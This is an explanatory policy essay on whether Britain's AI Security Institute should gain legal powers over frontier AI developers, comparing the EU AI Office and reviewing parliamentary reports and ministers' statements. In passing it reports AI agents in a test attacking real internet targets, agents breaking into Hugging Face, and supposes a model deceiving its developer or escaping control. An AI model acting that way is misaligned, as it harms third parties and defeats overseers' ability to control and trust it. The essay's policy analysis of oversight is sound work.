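- **Testing** means running experiments on the model, which may include versions without safeguards.
- **Publishing** means telling the public what the tests found, even if the developer objects.
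- **Ordering a fix** means making the developer repair a fault.
- **Stopping a release** means forbidding the developer to supply the model, or making it withdraw one already in use.

In British aviation, different bodies hold these powers. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can legally obtain wreckage, recordings and documents, and it publishes what it finds, but the power to ground an airline belongs to the Civil Aviation Authority. Parliament could likewise give AISI a legal right to see models without letting it stop a release.

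### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission all of these powers except a clear right to publish, and the Commission uses them through its AI Office. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI did not change that enforcement date. The powers had therefore been in force for less than two months when *Mint* published its column.

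The AI Office can begin by asking a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is obeying the Act, or if the office suspects a risk on a European scale, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through a software connection or other technical means. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the office can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

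A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

Developers don't need the AI Office's approval before a release, so the office might not act until people are already using a model. It also has doubtful authority over a model that a company uses only inside its own American offices. Even so, if "watchdog" in the column means a regulator, the AI Office fits much better than AISI does.

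The table compares the two bodies with the remedies that a committee of British MPs proposed in November.

| Power | AISI | EU AI Office | MPs' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand a model | No | Yes, including source code | A statutory power of access |
| Test it | Before release, only if the developer agrees | Yes, itself or through experts | Independent verification of safety claims |
| Publish results | Yes, but it withholds dangerous details and often the models' names | Limited by its duty to protect trade secrets | Compulsory incident reports, which would not in themselves make test results public |
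| Order a fix | No | Yes, after an evaluation raises serious concern | A legal duty on developers to prevent harm |
| Stop a release | No | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but developers need no prior approval | A power to restrict or halt deployment |

### The MPs' report

The proposals come from *Guardrails for growth*, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. The report doesn't bind ministers, but it is harder for them to dismiss than an opposition pamphlet because seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing Labour Party.

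The inquiry opened on 13 October with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who said they had left over safety concerns. MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). People who resign over safety are not typical of a company's staff, and the companies' representatives had the opposite bias, so it was useful to hear both on the same day.

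The committee's case is partly economic. It cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. It argues that businesses and the public won't adopt AI widely enough to get those gains unless they trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. That may be right, but more than a billion people already use AI under the existing rules, and the safety argument doesn't depend on the economic one.

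The committee found ten gaps in British law and practice:

1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. The state has no statutory power to obtain access to a model.
3. No independent body has to verify developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and developers' internal use of models are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to show evidence of safety before a release.
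6. Developers don't have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Irreversible releases need stronger safeguards. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
9. The law on liability and redress is inadequate for people whom AI harms.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Gaps 2, 3 and 7 are most relevant to the column because they concern what AISI would need to be more than an evaluator.

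The committee says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before its release. A statutory power would remove the developer's right to refuse, but Parliament would have to say what the developer must provide. A developer could satisfy a vague duty by giving AISI an ordinary customer account the day before launch, so a useful law would have to require developers to give AISI versions of the model without guardrails, internal documents and time to prepare.

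Independent verification requires more than access to a model. An outsider with the model can test a developer's claim that its filters catch almost every dangerous request, but checking claims about the developer's own conduct, such as how closely its staff watch agents during training, takes records and interviews. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, gave an example of the difficulty when he questioned Burnham on 30 November. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI for safety, according to the transcript he published, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some redactions may protect secrets that an attacker could use, but if the company decides what to remove, readers have to trust the company they wanted an outsider to check.

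The power to stop a release matters when AISI and a developer interpret the same test results differently. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action in that case. The developer can release the model anyway, and AISI can only publish its objection or tell ministers.

Even if Parliament granted all of these powers, their reach would be limited. Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and the committee accepts that these firms are outside British jurisdiction. Britain could ban a company from selling a model to British customers and fine it for disobeying, but could not easily stop it from training the model in California. This limit weakens the remedy for gap 4 more than the remedy for gap 7, except for work done in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

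The committee doesn't think any single law would be enough. It suggests combining rules on known risks, a general duty to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It has opened a call for evidence on the convention, which it hopes to see in 2027.

### Why the regulator might be a separate body

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says AISI's work depends on voluntary cooperation and talented staff, and that the government must protect both. The committee wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, with advice from researchers. Under that arrangement, AISI would supply the evidence and another body would apply the law.

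Separation would let researchers report an awkward result without also having to defend a ban in court. It would also avoid a conflict of interest. In July 2026, agents in an AISI test attacked real targets on the internet. A regulator of containment would investigate that kind of failure, and AISI could not credibly investigate itself.

A second committee had already asked for a new regulator, for different reasons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, concluded that many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates them. The committee also objected that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their models, which are often less able to find or prevent the fault. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the committee wanted an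 oversight body "with teeth" for the whole AI supply chain.

That body would have a much wider job than AISI. AISI does not examine most of the human rights committee's examples, which include sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. To do that job, AISI would need a new remit and many different specialists, as well as the powers the committee wants.

### The October clause

In September ministers avoided committing to a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

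At the Labour Party conference, Narayan sounded less willing to legislate. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

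John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, replied that Narayan had overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim by the owners. A developer can also buy licences. Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not stop developers from training a dangerous model abroad and selling it to British customers.

In mid-October the government tabled a clause that could cover such a model. It added the clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. The government could test their systems, make developers run their own tests, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

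The clause would apply to developers through their customers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as critical suppliers under the bill. A developer in San Francisco could come under British law without an office in Britain. The same could apply to the developer of an open-weight model that someone else had built a product on.

This would give the government something like the powers to demand and test a model, but use by an essential service is an odd trigger for frontier testing, because a new model may be dangerous before any British hospital or power station uses it. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organizations at first, so the clause might not have covered that model. The government would have a better chance if it could designate Anthropic itself as a supplier because of its older models and then ask about the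 new one, but that would depend on the wording of the designation.

Smith opposes the clause, partly because ministers introduced such wide powers so late. Smith expected Monday 26 October to be Parliament's only real chance to scrutinize it. But the bill had still not become law on 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office promised in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) to pass it and to table another amendment, on a review of whether it should cover government services.

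That announcement described the bill's rules for data centres, its 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks and its tougher fines. It did not mention inspecting AI developers, so it is unclear whether the October clause was still in the bill. Even if it was, the bill had not passed by early December, so AISI had no new power to demand a model.

### The directors' letter

On 29 November AISI's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published the next day. De Zoete and Burnikell told him that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that evidence showed this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far the process would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement.

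Burnham read two passages aloud to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. In the more worrying one, the directors wrote that, on the current course, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm. They said they believed this but remained highly uncertain.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the directors' warning that existing safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". The newspaper attributes the remark that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" to the letter, but Byrne's transcript shows that Burnham said it himself and was less cautious than the directors.

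The passages that Burnham and the newspaper quoted contain no request for legal powers, but they do undermine premise 5. The successful repairs of 2025 don't reveal this weakness, because OpenAI and Anthropic already knew how to strengthen a filter when they responded to AISI's findings. If a future test showed that a model was deceiving its developer, and nobody knew a reliable way to fix that, the developer's promise to fix it would mean little. The safe choice would be to withhold the model, which AISI cannot require.

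Burnham responded by asking for cooperation. He proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He told MPs that the checks might involve experts embedded in the companies, and that people in the companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed. In its announcement, the government created a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and said that the Budget had put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of public services. It also asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, but none of these measures obliges developers to accept that help.

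### The case for an evaluator without powers

Developers have more reason to be candid with AISI than with an inspector. If the prototypes and internal policies OpenAI shared in 2025 could have led to a fine or a ban, its lawyers would have wanted to review them first, and its engineers might have shared only what the law required. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grow.

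Testing without legal powers is also faster. AISI published its cyber results on Mythos Preview within a week of the model's announcement. A regulator that wanted to act on such results would have to give the company notice, consider its reply and prepare for an appeal. AISI can also change its tests whenever models improve, while a test written into law may be obsolete before Parliament can amend it.

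Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, put testing first for a related reason. He argued that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before they turn to regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). His argument has some merit. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A legal threshold based on AISI's November 2025 estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing would have been out of date within months.

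Supporters of legal powers can accept most of Bailey's argument and still want a law on access, because researchers cannot understand a model they are not allowed to examine. Not knowing the right safety threshold is a reason to delay writing one into law, but it is also a reason to guarantee that researchers can collect the evidence. On this view, Parliament should first create the power to demand access to a model and decide later when to stop a release. Bailey's use of the word "control" also raises the question of who must act if a developer's controls are poor.

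Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, objects to Britain alone making testing compulsory. On 6 December he told the BBC that the United States and China dominate frontier AI, so a British law could do little to restrain it. He warned that Britain could lose access to models developed abroad if it passed such a law, and that it needs those models to defend itself against attacks that use AI, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports.

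The threat he has in mind is real. Burnham said that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Defenders also use these models. In October, researchers using OpenAI's tools helped find the critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. A country that received such tools late would wait longer to repair such flaws.

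There is some evidence on how much regulation delays models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law in that period, so other causes must explain its 7%, perhaps including data protection law or the order in which companies usually enter markets. If the AI Act explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for four releases in every 100. That is a drawback, but a much smaller one than losing access to frontier models altogether. The percentages don't show how important the delayed models were or how long people waited for them.

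Reynolds could answer that Britain has less bargaining power than the EU. Its market is much smaller, so a developer might accept European rules but decide that a separate British test was not worth the trouble. The White House also objected in September, when AISI's access to American models was voluntary, and might object more strongly if a foreign agency could legally demand that access.

But what happened in September also weakens his argument, because Britain lost early access without having passed any law. And his warning was about legislation that restricts the pace of development, which a duty to show AISI a model need not do if AISI finishes its tests before the planned release date.

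The day before Reynolds spoke, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), had argued for a firmer arrangement. She wanted developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release, and wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and medicine. She also compared more than £2 trillion of annual world spending on AI with £80 million for AISI, a ratio of 25,000 to 1. Her proposal conflicts with Reynolds's position if she meant a British law, but not if she meant an international requirement or an industry norm.

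### The case for legal powers

A company can withdraw its voluntary cooperation at any time, and this problem predates the dispute over Mythos 5.1. In 2024 MPs found that the institute had been unable to examine some developers' models before release, despite the promises made at Bletchley Park. They wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. Naming a company puts pressure on it without a new law, but ministers must be willing to embarrass a company whose cooperation they still need. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked in Parliament about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said that it could also help to keep people safe, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

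A developer may also choose not to act on what AISI finds. The complaint in the Lords that Anthropic released its June models despite weaknesses AISI had found has gone unanswered. The complaint doesn't prove that the company ignored a serious warning, but the lack of an answer shows how little Parliament can learn about such a case. Under the existing arrangement, a developer may reject AISI's advice for any reason, or none, and need not explain its decision to the public.

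Defenders of voluntary testing reply that developers act on findings, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Companies have their own reasons to avoid a disaster, which could bring lawsuits, lost customers and much harsher regulation. But those incentives are weakest when a fix would delay an important release and a rival is about to launch.

The two sides' disagreement can be traced to three chances: that a developer shares a dangerous model, that testers then find the danger, and that the developer then deals with it. Multiplying them gives the chance that testing prevents the harm. A power to demand models makes sharing more likely, and powers to order fixes or stop releases make it more likely that the developer deals with the danger. Money and skill mainly make testers more likely to find it.

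Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.9, *d* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.8. Voluntary testing then works about 50% of the time. If legal powers raised both *a* and *f* to 1, testing would work 70% of the time, but the gain would disappear if developers became so guarded that *d* fell to 0.5. If cooperation were more reliable, with *a* and *f* both at 0.95, voluntary testing would work about 63% of the time. Legal powers would then make testing less effective if they pushed *d* below about 0.63.

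The case for keeping AISI an evaluator, rather than making it a regulator, is strongest if companies nearly always cooperate and would be less candid with a regulator. The events of September make the assumption of cooperation look optimistic, at least for the models that matter most. The assumption about candour is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody has compared what the same company tells a voluntary tester and a regulator.

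A separate regulator, as in aviation, could reduce the loss of candour but would not remove it. Developers would treat AISI as the regulator's investigator if it had to pass on every finding, but the regulator might not learn of a serious danger if AISI could keep everything confidential. Parliament would have to choose a rule between these extremes, perhaps requiring AISI to pass on only findings that meet a published threshold of harm. Nobody has yet set that threshold, which is the first gap the committee identified.

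### A wider role for AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to have influence that does not depend on early access to models. They propose that it help set requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which certifies testing laboratories and similar bodies, could then approve firms that met them. The government has calculated that, with the right support, Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks AI systems, could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

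Their plan could give the government some power as a customer. A health service or electricity network could refuse to buy a model until an approved firm had tested it. A developer that withheld the model from testers would lose that contract but could still release it to others. This requires less legislation than a general power to stop releases and would probably provoke less opposition in Washington.

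Purchasing rules wouldn't protect anyone from a model that criminals use, or from one that escapes its developer's control before release. A commercial tester also has a reason to please the developers who pay it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the plan would need a political decision to widen AISI's remit. A wider remit might draw scarce staff away from frontier tests.

They also want AISI to specialize in verification, the technology for checking whether developers and governments keep their promises. They argue that Britain could be an honest broker because AISI belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers, and they suggest a partnership with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious research. But Onwurah wrote in her September letter that ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a senior lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to stay on as chair, which she called a clear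 conflict of interest. AISI would need to settle that question first if it hopes to verify Anthropic's promises.

### An international agreement

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, for 2027. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use the role to lead on global guardrails against losing control of powerful AI, but only if the United States and China take part. Burnham similarly wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, and AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the group's meeting in Miami.

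An international agreement would answer Reynolds's objection to acting alone. If every important market required the same tests, a developer would gain nothing by avoiding Britain, and companies would have less reason to fear that caution would help a rival. The United States and China both belong to the G20 and signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The necessary partners, however, may not want binding rules. President Trump opposed new AI regulation throughout the autumn, and September's White House accord was voluntary. Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, and no later agreement can recall those weights. G20 leaders work by consensus and issue declarations that no court enforces, so the compact could be a broader version of the promises that already failed to guarantee AISI's access.

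The leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act. Business Quarter reports that he has not ruled out introducing protections before the talks finish. Even a successful treaty would need national law to enforce it, because a government that promises independent testing must be able to make its companies comply. Britain would then need at least some of the powers its ministers were reluctant to create in December 2026.
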